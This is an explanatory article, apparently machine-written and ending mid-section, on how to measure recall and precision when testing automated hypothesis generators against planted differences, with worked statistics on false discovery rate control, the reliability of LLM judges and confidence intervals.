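# Planted-difference benchmarks for automated hypothesis generators: measuring recall and precision

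## What a planted-difference benchmark is and why it is needed

An automated hypothesis generator is a system that takes two sets of texts and outputs plain-language statements about how they differ. The texts may be patient reports on two drugs, essays with high and low marks, or two AI models' responses to the same prompts. Some generators instead examine a single model and describe what it tends to do. A planted-difference benchmark tests a generator on texts or models into which someone has put a known difference. The tester checks whether the generator reports that difference and what else it reports.

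A comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows why planted-difference benchmarks are needed. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent the stable release and a later preview the same 1,000 prompts, drawn from real conversations between users and chatbots, and passed the paired responses to two hypothesis generators. Both generators reported that the preview uses more tables and headings. One also reported that the stable version tends to write in continuous narrative, while the other reported that the preview uses more mathematical notation.

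The researchers could check two of the claims on the list by counting. Tables rose from 0.7% of responses to 13.9%, and equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. They had no such count for "continuous narrative" and relied on a language model as judge, which found the behaviour in 15.6% of fresh response pairs and attributed it to the right version in 84.6% of those. For the claim about headings, the judge was right 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Averaged over all hypotheses, the judge's accuracy was 63.4% for one generator and 72.3% for the other, so a fair part of each list has only weak evidence behind it.

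The reader has no evidence about whether the list is complete. Kempf and colleagues state that their evaluation covers only the differences that a generator found and cannot detect the ones it missed.

Running several generators can reveal differences that one of them missed, but not differences that all of them missed. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran three generators over the same responses to find what set OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B apart from nine other models. Only one list mentioned corrupted characters, which a judge found 35 percentage points more often in this model's responses than in those of its closest rival. The other two lists mentioned "TL;DR" summaries (a gap of about 17 points), for which the first list had only a loose equivalent. All three mentioned tables, but the measured gap was 38, 35 or 8 points depending on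 how each generator worded the claim. Each list lacked something that another generator found and the judge confirmed.

### Generators that propose and validate

Most generators follow one of two designs. The older one splits the work between a proposer, which reads a few texts and suggests hypotheses, and a validator, which checks each hypothesis against many more texts. This design goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), which used it because its proposer, GPT-3, could take in only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Each prompt held five texts from each of the two groups being compared and an unfinished sentence for the model to complete: "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Because ten texts are too few to support a claim about thousands, the researchers collected 60 candidates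 from different samples, had a second model test each one on 400 random pairs of texts, and kept the best five.

Checking the proposed descriptions improved the results a lot. Without a validator, a mid-sized GPT-3 came close to the human description of the classes on 4 of 54 classification datasets. Adding a validator alone raised this to 17, and fine-tuning the proposer as well raised it to 33.

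Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the design more general in a successor system, described in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. They called the task D5 and gave the proposer a goal, such as "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B", along with the texts. The system compares two sets of texts, called a corpus pair, but has access to only half of each corpus. The proposer uses random samples and the goal to generate 60 hypotheses. Each must be a predicate that is true or false of a single text, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". The validator, a smaller model fine-tuned on crowdworkers' judgements, then checks whether each predicate holds for each text. The system discards every hypothesis that fails a strict statistical test, and repeats the whole process with the two corpora swapped.

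The quantity under test is the validity of a hypothesis *h*:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

Here $T(h,x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how certain it is that *h* is true of text *x*, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a corpus. Validity, V, is the mean truth of *h* on corpus A minus its mean truth on corpus B. If 30% of the reports on drug A mention paranoia and 10% of those on drug B do, V is 0.2. A value of 0 means no difference, 1 means that *h* is true of every text in A and none in B, and a negative value means that the mean is higher on B. For the final evaluation, Zhong and colleagues based T on the judgments of three crowdworkers per text and used the half of the data that had been held out from the generator. Inside the generator, T comes from the validator model instead, so the accuracy of the system's own estimate of V depends on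 the accuracy of that model's judgments.

A hypothesis can have high validity without being useful. If corpus A contains essays with high marks and corpus B contains essays with low marks, "achieves higher scores" has high validity by construction but doesn't identify any difference in style.

Later systems arrange these parts differently. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, show the proposer about 20 pairs of responses to related prompts. A second model then scores responses to prompts the proposer was not given, without being told which model wrote each one. In Kempf and colleagues' method, a language model lists the differences within each pair of responses, a clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as one hypothesis. They drop a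 group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

### Generators that rank SAE features

The other design measures first and describes the results in words afterwards. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features. For each token, the language model computes a vector $\mathbf{x}$, which the SAE turns into a much longer vector, $\mathbf{a} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$. The SAE is trained to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ from $\mathbf{a}$ while keeping almost all entries of $\mathbf{a}$ at zero. As a result, single entries tend to respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs or text stuck in a loop.

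Jiang and colleagues turn this into a generator as follows.

1. They feed every text to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose SAE has 65,536 features. The reader need not be the model that wrote the texts.
2. For each text and each feature they keep the highest activation on any token. If it is above zero, the text counts as having the feature.
3. For each feature they subtract the share of texts that have it in one corpus from the share in the other, and rank the features by the result.
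4. A language model writes new labels for the top 200 features, looking at ten texts in which the feature fires and ten in which it does not. It then condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses.
5. A judge model checks each hypothesis against the responses.

The ranking step uses the validity formula again, with "feature *i* fires in *x*" in place of $T(h,x)$. A proposer writes a hypothesis after seeing only a handful of texts, so it misses anything that doesn't appear in them. The SAE method covers all the texts before any hypothesis is written, and it cost Jiang and colleagues between half and an eighth as much as the language-model baselines. But it can rank only the features it has. Jiang and colleagues found ready-made labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire, the company that released the SAE, had removed many harmful ones.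 If so, the method could miss harmful behaviour.

Describing a feature in words also loses information. Kempf and colleagues' language-model generator reported that the preview version of Gemini uses tables, while their SAE-based generator reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in raw text. They also found reason to give the reader the prompt along with the response, since "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds on a variant by Movva and colleagues that uses regression instead of plain subtraction to pick the features that best predict a label.

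### Why real data come without an answer key

Researchers usually test a language system by comparing its output with human-written answers. Zhong and colleagues call this infeasible for D5, because the task is to find what people do not know yet. The corpora in their collection of real problems average 17,000 texts each, and two corpora of that size differ in more ways than anyone could write down.

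Where human answers do exist, they can be worse than the generator's. The 2022 test by Zhong and colleagues covered 54 datasets, including SUBJ, which many researchers had used as a collection of subjective and objective sentences. The generator said that one class consists of movie reviews and the other of plot summaries. The dataset was in fact built that way, which several later papers had overlooked. A scorer using "is subjective" as the reference answer might well mark the generator's better answer wrong.

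On real data, a tester can check whether each reported hypothesis is true, though this takes work. The tester cannot count the true differences that the generator missed, because that requires a list of all true differences. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, which studies systems that search a single model for patterns of behaviour. Statisticians would normally ask for the power of such a search, the probability that it detects an effect that exists. The researchers call power ill-defined here because nobody can enumerate or sample the true effects, so they count confirmed discoveries instead. Such a count can be used to rank two generators on the same model, but not to determine whether the better one found 90% of the true effects or 10%.

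Planting differences supplies the missing list of real differences, or at least one difference known to be real. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) makes this argument about a related problem, auditing how models answer under different personas. It argues that with real answers, nobody can tell whether an effect flagged by a method is real. Its benchmark therefore keeps the structure of real answers and plants known effects in them. The tester can then check whether a method finds a planted effect, and can also run the method with nothing planted, in which case every flag is false.

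Researchers plant differences in four ways:

- **In whole corpora.** A language model writes two corpora to order, one mostly about sports and the other mostly about art, as in SynD5, the synthetic companion to D5.
- **In a few documents.** The tester slips a small number of unusual texts into a large ordinary collection; Jiang and colleagues put 10 among 990.
- **By a prompt.** One of two identical models receives a hidden instruction, such as a persona to adopt, and the generator compares the responses, as in the tests by Pope and colleagues.
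- **By training.** The tester fine-tunes a copy of a model until it shows a chosen behaviour, and a generator or, in an auditing game, a team of investigators has to find out what it is.

Methods of planting a difference vary in how much else they change. Adding an instruction or inserting a few texts leaves the rest of the material unchanged, but training changes other things too, which matters when measuring recall and precision.

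### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of planted differences that the generator reports. If a tester plants 20 differences and the generator reports 13 of them, recall is 65%. Precision is the share of reported hypotheses that are correct. If the generator reports 40 hypotheses and 13 are correct, precision is 32.5%. Computing either number requires a judge, usually a language model, to decide whether, for example, "offers reckless investment tips" means the same thing as "gives risky financial advice".

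"Correct" can mean either planted or true of the data, though, and the choice can greatly change a generator's scores. Kempf and colleagues compared the open model Qwen 2.5 7B with a copy that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both hypothesis generators reported the harmful advice. One also reported, accurately, that the copy gives far shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens against 496. Nobody had deliberately planted that difference, but a user of the generator would surely want to know about it. Reporting it lowers precision if "correct" means planted and raises precision if "correct" means true of the data.

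The two meanings differ more for their other trained model, a copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither generator reported this assumption, so recall was zero. The differences they did report were largely real but unrelated to what the trainers had planted. Both reported shorter and more repetitive answers, and the judge's verdicts on fresh prompts agreed with one statement about length 97% of the time.

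The prompt bank, the fixed set of prompts used to draw out the responses, partly explains that zero. The assumption did appear when the model was asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out, and even on those it appeared rarely and no more often than in the original model, so no reader of the responses could have found it. Recall therefore measures a generator together with its prompts, and a low figure alone does not show which of them failed.

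### How many of the reports are false?

Outside a benchmark, the validator's statistical test is the main protection against false reports. The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that *h* is no more often true of corpus A than of corpus B, or $V(h) \le 0$. It then computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. A p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, it falls at or below any number *c* with probability at most *c* (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). A tester who accepts every hypothesis with a valid p-value up to 0.05 will therefore accept any given false one at most 5% of the time.

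A difference can have a small p-value and still be too small to matter. With thousands of texts on each side, a validity of 0.02, or two texts in a hundred, can easily pass the test.

Generators test many hypotheses at once, which creates a multiple testing problem. Both systems by Zhong and colleagues produce 60 candidates. If all 60 were false, about 3 would still pass by chance at the 0.05 level, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates for the same number of tests. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 95%. The D5 system sets its threshold at 0.001, which lowers the expected number of false passes to 0.06. However, a strict threshold also rejects real differences that are weak.

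The false discovery rate (FDR) offers a middle way. Let *R* be the number of hypotheses a generator reports and *F* the number of those that are false. Then

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The maximum in the denominator only prevents division by zero when the list is empty. Madras and colleagues liken the FDR to precision. For a list that is not empty, the fraction inside the brackets is one minus precision, where "correct" means true of the data. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns against the common misreading that an FDR of 5% means a 5% chance that the list contains a mistake. If the actual rate reaches 5%, a list of 400 findings will contain about 20 mistakes.

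The standard way to keep the FDR below a chosen level is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues use in their generator at 5%. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the one at rank *i* with $i\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is no greater than its threshold, and report every hypothesis up to that rank. With five hypotheses and a level of 10%:

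| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | no |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | no |

The largest rank that passes is 3, so the procedure gives three discoveries. Every hypothesis up to that rank counts, even one that misses its own threshold. If the second and third p-values had been 0.05 and 0.055, the second would have missed its threshold of 0.04, but all three would still count because the third would have met its threshold of 0.06. The 10% is an average over many uses of the procedure, so any particular list of three may contain anywhere from zero to three false hypotheses.

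The guarantee requires, among other things, valid p-values, and they are not valid if the generator picks its hypotheses and tests them on the same texts. A proposer that has just read ten texts will describe those ten well. *The Statistical Compass* lists generating hypotheses from the data among the practices that can break the guarantee. Pope and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate prompts for proposing and testing. The D5 system runs its own filter on the half of the data the proposer sampled from and leaves the untouched half for the evaluators. A validator that consistently misreads texts in one direction is a worse threat, because it gives false hypotheses small p-values that no correction for multiple testing will catch.

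The guarantee also depends on how the tests are related. It holds if they are independent or satisfy a technical form of positive dependence. Hypotheses such as "uses tables" and "uses structured formatting" tend to be true together, so the tests in most generators are not independent. It is less clear how much harm this does. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved a twenty-year-old conjecture that the procedure controls the FDR for all correlated two-sided tests on normally distributed data. However, the excess proven in his counterexample is tiny, with an FDR just above 1.04% at a level of 1%. His result also does not apply directly to the generators of Zhong, Pope and their colleagues, because those generators use one-sided tests.

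Two remedies are valid however the tests depend on one another. One is to divide the level by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, where $m$ is the number of hypotheses. For five hypotheses, this lowers 10% to about 4.4%, and the three discoveries in the table remain. For 60 hypotheses, the divisor is about 4.7. Madras and colleagues instead replace p-values with e-values, which average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so large values count as evidence against it. They then use the matching procedure, eBH. Adding it to existing language-model methods reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries.

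## How recall and precision are scored against planted differences

Suppose a tester trains a copy of a language model to flatter the user, give risky financial advice and recommend one brand of phone. A hypothesis generator compares the copy's responses with the original model's and reports ten hypotheses. Three are about flattery: "flatters the user", "praises the user's ideas before answering" and "calls ordinary questions brilliant". A fourth, "suggests borrowing money to buy cryptocurrency", matches the planted financial advice. None of the ten mentions phones. Three more, such as "gives shorter answers", are true of the responses although the tester didn't plant them, and the last three are false.

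This one list yields three scores:

| Score | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2/3 | How many of the planted differences does the generator find? |
| Precision against the plants | 4/10 | How much of the list is about something the tester planted? |
| Precision against the data | 7/10 | How much of the list can a reader believe? |

Counting the true but unplanted findings as errors understates precision. A score of 4/10 implies that six hypotheses are wrong, when only three are. Another generator that reported the same four matches and six false hypotheses would also score 4/10, even though only four of its hypotheses would be true, compared with seven from the first generator.

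A generator that reported ten small but real differences and none of the planted ones would score 10/10 on precision against the data, so that score means little unless recall is reported with it.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) shows how testers who control how the data are generated can check claims they didn't plant. Its benchmark, OpenHypBench, consists of 15 large tables generated from hidden causal models, with a total of 351 planted mechanisms. One hypothesis might be that going more than 47 days without a purchase makes a customer six percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator tests this by changing that variable in the hidden model, drawing 60,000 paired samples and measuring the effect on the outcome. A hypothesis that passes counts as correct whether or not anyone planted it. By this measure, the paper's own system, HypAgent, had a precision of 0.47 and a recall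 of 0.51.

Collections of text have no hidden causal model to check claims against. People who test text generators therefore measure how often a claim holds in new responses or, like Madras and colleagues, try to replicate findings to estimate what share are false.

### What counts as a match

Recall and precision against the plants both depend on how closely a hypothesis must match the planted difference. A strict judge might accept only "flatters the user" from the list above, since the other three matches describe narrower behaviours. Recall would then fall from 2/3 to 1/3, and precision against the plants from 4/10 to 1/10. Precision against the data would stay at 7/10, because the narrower statements are still true.

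Published scores depend on how strict the matching rule is. On SynD5, the synthetic benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, the best system scored 27% when the judge required an equivalent statement and 53% when a similar one was enough. *MOOSE-Chem2* (2025), which tests generators of chemistry hypotheses, splits each correct answer into components. A language model scores how well the generated hypothesis recalls each component, from 0 to 3. "Soft recall" counts every component that scores above 0, while "hard recall" divides the total score by the maximum possible. The best method had a soft recall of 40.4% and a hard recall of 23.0%. Two weaker methods dropped from 31.5% to 17.7% and from 16.6% to 9.9%, so the stricter rule did not change the ranking.

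Some testers give partial credit: 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related statement and 0 for anything else. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this scale for generators that compare sets of images. Jiang and colleagues use it for the top five SAE features in corpora with known differences, and report averages of 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. Some features matched the known difference directly, while others were indirect, such as "Q/A transition points in educational content" for an organized tone. An average of 0.75 could mean that half the scores were 1 and half were 0.5, or that three-quarters were 1 and the rest 0. Readers need the separate counts to tell these quite different results apart.

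Generators also differ in how general their hypotheses are. Jiang and colleagues found that SAE-based hypotheses tend to describe specific features, such as asking clarifying questions, while language models propose broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning. A strict rule therefore favours whichever method's hypotheses are about as general as the tester's description of the plant, though both methods may have picked up the same difference.

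One way to limit this is to fix in advance which details a match must include. In OpenHypBench, a hypothesis must have the right variables, form, conditions and direction, and an effect size within 10% of the true value. If the true effect is six percentage points, a claimed effect between 5.4 and 6.6 points meets the size requirement. Most failures in its tests came after a system had found a relevant variable, so giving credit for the variable alone might have produced much higher recall.

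### Duplicates, bundled claims and longer lists

The three hypotheses about flattery count once for recall, since they all describe the same plant. For precision, the tester can either merge them or count them separately. Merging them shortens the list from ten hypotheses to eight and lowers precision to 2/8 against the plants and 5/8 against the data. If they are counted separately, a generator can raise its precision by rephrasing its highest-confidence finding. The D5 system of Zhong and colleagues repeated a finding in this way, reporting both that airline reviews mention "the rude and unprofessional attitude of the staff" and that they mention "the staff being rude and unhelpful". The researchers acknowledge that their metrics do not reward diverse findings.

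A tester who merges duplicates must also decide which version to keep. *Searching for What Matters* keeps the first, whether or not the evidence supports it. Keeping the best-supported version would let a generator make several guesses about one mechanism without lowering its precision.

Pope and colleagues identify duplicate hypotheses by comparing scores rather than wording. A model scores the same set of responses under each hypothesis, and they group hypotheses whose scores rise and fall together. They use this only to give readers a shorter list, but a tester could also use it when measuring recall and precision. However, it would merge two separate habits that always appeared in the same responses.

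Bundled hypotheses, which make several claims at once, cause the opposite problem. Pope and colleagues' generator tends to produce them because it keeps the hypotheses that best help a model tell which system wrote a response, and several clues help more than one. One of its hypotheses is that the original model adds narrative asides, contradicts itself and occasionally endorses problematic statements, while the altered model reasons step by step and states its ethical limits. The researchers point out that a hypothesis can pass their test even if some of its clauses are inaccurate. Their matching judge checks whether the planted trait is among the differences described, so false claims in the same hypothesis don't lower the score.

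Splitting bundles before scoring fixes this. If "flatters the user" had come with two false claims, the list would contain twelve claims, and precision against the data would be 7/12. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) splits both the generated hypothesis and the correct one into sub-hypotheses. It then pairs generated sub-hypotheses with correct ones when a GPT-4 judge considers them to apply in the same context. It scores the pairing with F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision *P* and recall *R*, and then compares the variables within each pair.

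A longer list has more chances to include the planted difference. Dunlap and colleagues score a ranked list by the best of its top *k* answers. On their hardest image sets, their system scored 61% with one answer and 80% with five. Luck can produce such gains. If each hypothesis has an independent 20% chance of matching, a list of five contains a match with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, and a list of ten with probability 89%. A fair comparison therefore allows each generator the same number of hypotheses. *Searching for What Matters* did this, and HypAgent kept its lead in recall.

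The unit of counting matters for the same reason. For each planted persona, Pope and colleagues collected hypotheses from up to 35 groups of prompts, which they call contexts. In every run, at least one context yielded a match, but on average only 65% of contexts did. The result per run applies to a user who can run the whole audit, while the result per context is the better guide for someone who tries only one kind of prompt.

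A rule that accepts any match is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of non-matching hypotheses, and its errors are independent, it has an 83% chance of accepting at least one out of 35. Errors at that rate could not produce an average of 65%, but they could easily explain a persona that matched in only one or two contexts.

### How reliable matching judges are

A language model judges whether a hypothesis matches the planted difference. It receives a description of the difference and one hypothesis, plus instructions and sometimes a few examples, and returns a grade or a yes or no. Pope and colleagues ask the judge whether the altered model was found to show the named trait more than the original, and tell it to aim for specificity.

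To check this judge, two of the researchers labelled 60 hypotheses themselves. The judge had accepted 30 of these and rejected the other 30. One researcher agreed with it on 83% of them and the other on 77%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 77%. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Since the judge accepted exactly half of the sample, chance agreement with it is 50%. The judge and one researcher agreed on 50 of 60 hypotheses, which gives a kappa of $(0.833 - 0.5)/0.5$, or 0.67. Kappa was 0.53 for the judge and the other researcher, and 0.55 for the two researchers. The judge therefore agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a fairly low standard, since all three gave the same label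 to only 41 of the 60 hypotheses.

Exact agreement between language-model judges and experts tends to be lower on finer scales. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judges matched the combined labels of five experts 92% of the time on whether a proposed law was valid, but 66.7% of the time on a five-level score for the law's structure. Nearly all the remaining structure scores were one level off. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) used judges to grade how far lists of five answers agreed in meaning. On 100 lists, the judges gave the same grade as two experts 66% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time.

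Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4's match scores for 200 proposed differences with the average scores of four annotators and found a correlation of 0.80. This shows that GPT-4 and the annotators rank the differences in a similar order, but a judge that consistently scored too high could correlate just as well and would inflate recall.

A high correlation can also come mostly from easy cases. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges that rate whether two entries refer to the same thing. Over all pairs, the judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 to 0.92. Among true matches alone, under prompts that exposed the labels, the correlation was only 0.23 to 0.41. Some of the drop may come from a lack of variation in human ratings of the true matches, which averaged 9.8, compared with about 1.9 for non-matches. Even so, a judge can separate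 obvious matches from obvious non-matches and still grade close ones poorly. Hypotheses that are nearly right are the hard cases for a matching judge, so a validation sample needs plenty of them.

Agreement between several language models does not show that they are right either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges rated how comprehensive some legal reasoning was. Their agreement coefficient was 0.41, against 0.09 for three human annotators, but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The annotators disagreed so much that their average is a noisy standard, which limits how high these correlations could be. Even so, the judges' agreement with each other would have made them seem far more accurate than they were.

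The task closest to matching hypotheses is probably judging whether two criticisms of a scientific paper are similar, which Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. On 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 accepted 87.1% of true matches (its sensitivity) and rejected 96.8% of non-matches (its specificity). A judge with this specificity accepts about 3% of non-matches, so if it accepted 3% of a generator's hypotheses, all of those it accepted could be false matches.

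### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra recovers the true match rate from the observed one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Let $\theta$ be the true share of outputs that match, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The share that the judge accepts, *p*, is made up of true matches it accepts and non-matches it accepts by mistake:

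$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 accepts 20% of outputs, the true rate is $(0.20 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 - 1) = 0.15/0.85$, or about 17.6%.

The correction is small here because the judge's errors partly cancel out. Among 1,000 outputs there would be about 176 true matches, of which the judge accepts 159 and misses 18 (figures are rounded). It also accepts about 41 of the 824 non-matches. It therefore accepts about 200 outputs, only 24 more than the number of true matches, but a fifth of those it accepts are wrong, and the formula cannot identify which ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case in which a judge made 24 errors but shifted the measured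 rate by only four percentage points, because 8 were false positives and 16 were false negatives.

The formula suits rates calculated per hypothesis, such as precision against the plants. Recall is calculated per plant, so the judge's error rates for single hypotheses do not apply to it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns about this kind of mismatch in its test of a judge, which measured sensitivity per type of failure when it was needed per conversational turn. None of the ten hypotheses in the example is about phones, but the judge compares each of them with the phone plant. If its specificity is 0.95 and its errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that it accepts at least one, making recall 3/3 instead of 2/3. To correct recall, the tester would need to know how often the judge's verdict on a whole list is wrong.

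Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labelled. Pope and colleagues sampled equal numbers of hypotheses that the judge had accepted and rejected. A tester can use such a sample to estimate how often the judge's "yes" is right, but also needs the judge's overall acceptance rate to estimate sensitivity, which is how often a true match gets a "yes".

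A tester without human labels can still estimate a judge's specificity with a negative control, a set of pairs that should not match, such as a planted difference from one problem and a hypothesis from an unrelated one. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) had no human evaluators, so it used a negative control for a judge that decides whether generated research hypotheses appear in later papers. Unrelated pairs are probably easier to reject than near misses, so this method likely overstates a judge's specificity.

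The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If sensitivity and specificity sum to 1, the judge is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero. If they sum to 1.2, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected rate. Too few labels can also make the correction unstable. For one of its datasets, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

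A judge's error rate also varies with the material, and the same work found 2.3% error on one catalogue and 21.8% on another. A judge may have more trouble with granular SAE hypotheses than with the broader ones that language models write. Using the same sensitivity and specificity for both could then create a spurious difference between the generators or hide a real one.

An alternative called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines, does not need sensitivity or specificity. It starts from the match rate that people found in the calibration set and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on all the outputs and its rate on the calibration set:

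$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Suppose people accept 18% of the calibration set, while the judge accepts 21% of it and 20% of all outputs. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 18% minus the one-point difference between the judge's two rates, or 17%. With $\lambda = 0$, the judge has no influence. The method sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. It requires new human labels for each generator, whereas a tester can reuse a known sensitivity and specificity if they stay the same across generators.

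Either way, the calibration set adds uncertainty, which the reported interval should include. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method for allocating the human labels to make the interval as short as possible.

### How much a few plants can show

Even a perfect judge cannot make up for a small number of plants. If a generator finds 10 out of 14, its recall is 71%, but with 14 other plants of the same kind it might have been quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

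$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, *n* is the number of plants and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 out of 14, the interval runs from about 45% to 88%, so the generator might miss anywhere from one in eight to more than half of such differences. For 100 out of 140, which is the same recall, the interval runs from 63% to 78%. For the two out of three plants at the start of this section, it runs from 21% to 94%.

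The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails in cases that often arise in benchmarks. If a generator finds all 14 plants, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 78% to 100%.

The judge's calibration has sampling error too. If the judge correctly rejects 19 of 20 human-labeled non-matches, its estimated specificity is 0.95, as in the worked correction, but the confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 0.99. If the true specificity were 0.80, the corrected match rate would be zero instead of 17.6%.

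Running the generator again on the same plants adds little to the estimate of recall. Pope and colleagues planted 36 personas and ran the generator four times on each, recovering the persona in all 144 runs. Treating the runs as independent would put the lower end of the interval at 97%. But in their analysis of how recovery varied, the choice of persona accounted for 81.5% of the variance and the choice of run for only 0.7%. The four runs on each persona are nearly duplicates, so 36 is a better sample size, which lowers the bottom of the interval to 90%.

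Comparisons between generators need care for the same reason. Suppose one generator finds 10 of 14 plants and another finds 7 of those 10 and no others, so they differ on three plants. If the two were equally good, all three differences would favour the same generator a quarter of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that either is better. Six differences, all in one direction, would bring that probability below 5%; five would not.

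## Tests on whole corpora built to differ in a known way

A difference that runs through a whole corpus should be the easiest kind to find, since even a proposer that reads only ten texts will get several examples of it. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues tested a generator on 54 datasets with differences of this kind that nobody had planted. People had already sorted each dataset's texts into two classes and written short descriptions of the positive class, and the researchers compared the generator's five best descriptions with these.

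The researchers graded 1,350 descriptions from five versions of the system by hand, without knowing which version had written each one. Descriptions that meant the same as the human one got the top grade. The second grade was for those with a close but different meaning, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports". The third was for correlated statements, such as "people needs shelter" for "there is an earthquake", and the last was for unrelated ones. The best version, which used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as proposer, earned the top grade on 31 datasets and the second grade on 10 more, together 76% of the datasets.

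They had also tried BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. The best version scored 0.930 and the worst 0.899, although hand grading had given them 41 and 4 datasets out of 54. Later benchmarks used language models as judges instead.

This system's fine-tuning data already used planted differences. The researchers wrote 302 hypotheses, such as "loves school", and had GPT-3 generate texts that satisfy each one. Crowdworkers removed the texts that failed, and the proposer was then trained to recover the hypothesis from five texts that satisfied it and five that did not. To check that the proposer wasn't just repeating hypotheses from this list, the researchers tested a version that could output only those hypotheses. It came close on 10 datasets, compared with 33 for the moderate-sized fine-tuned proposer.

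### SynD5: one planted difference and one distractor

A year later, Zhong and colleagues used the same method to build a test, SynD5. GPT-4 and Claude, a model from Anthropic, wrote 54,000 texts for it. Each prompt specified a random combination of topic, genre and language, for example a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes.

Each of the 300 problems uses two of these three dimensions. One is the target and the other is the distractor, a real difference that the generator should not report. Suppose the target is topic and the distractor is language. All ten texts in corpus A are in English and all ten in corpus B are in French. In corpus A, 60%, 80% or 100% of the texts are about sports, and the same share of corpus B is about art. The generator receives a goal, "understand how Corpus A differs from Corpus B in terms of topic", and sometimes one or two example hypotheses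 about other topics. The correct answer is "is sports-related".

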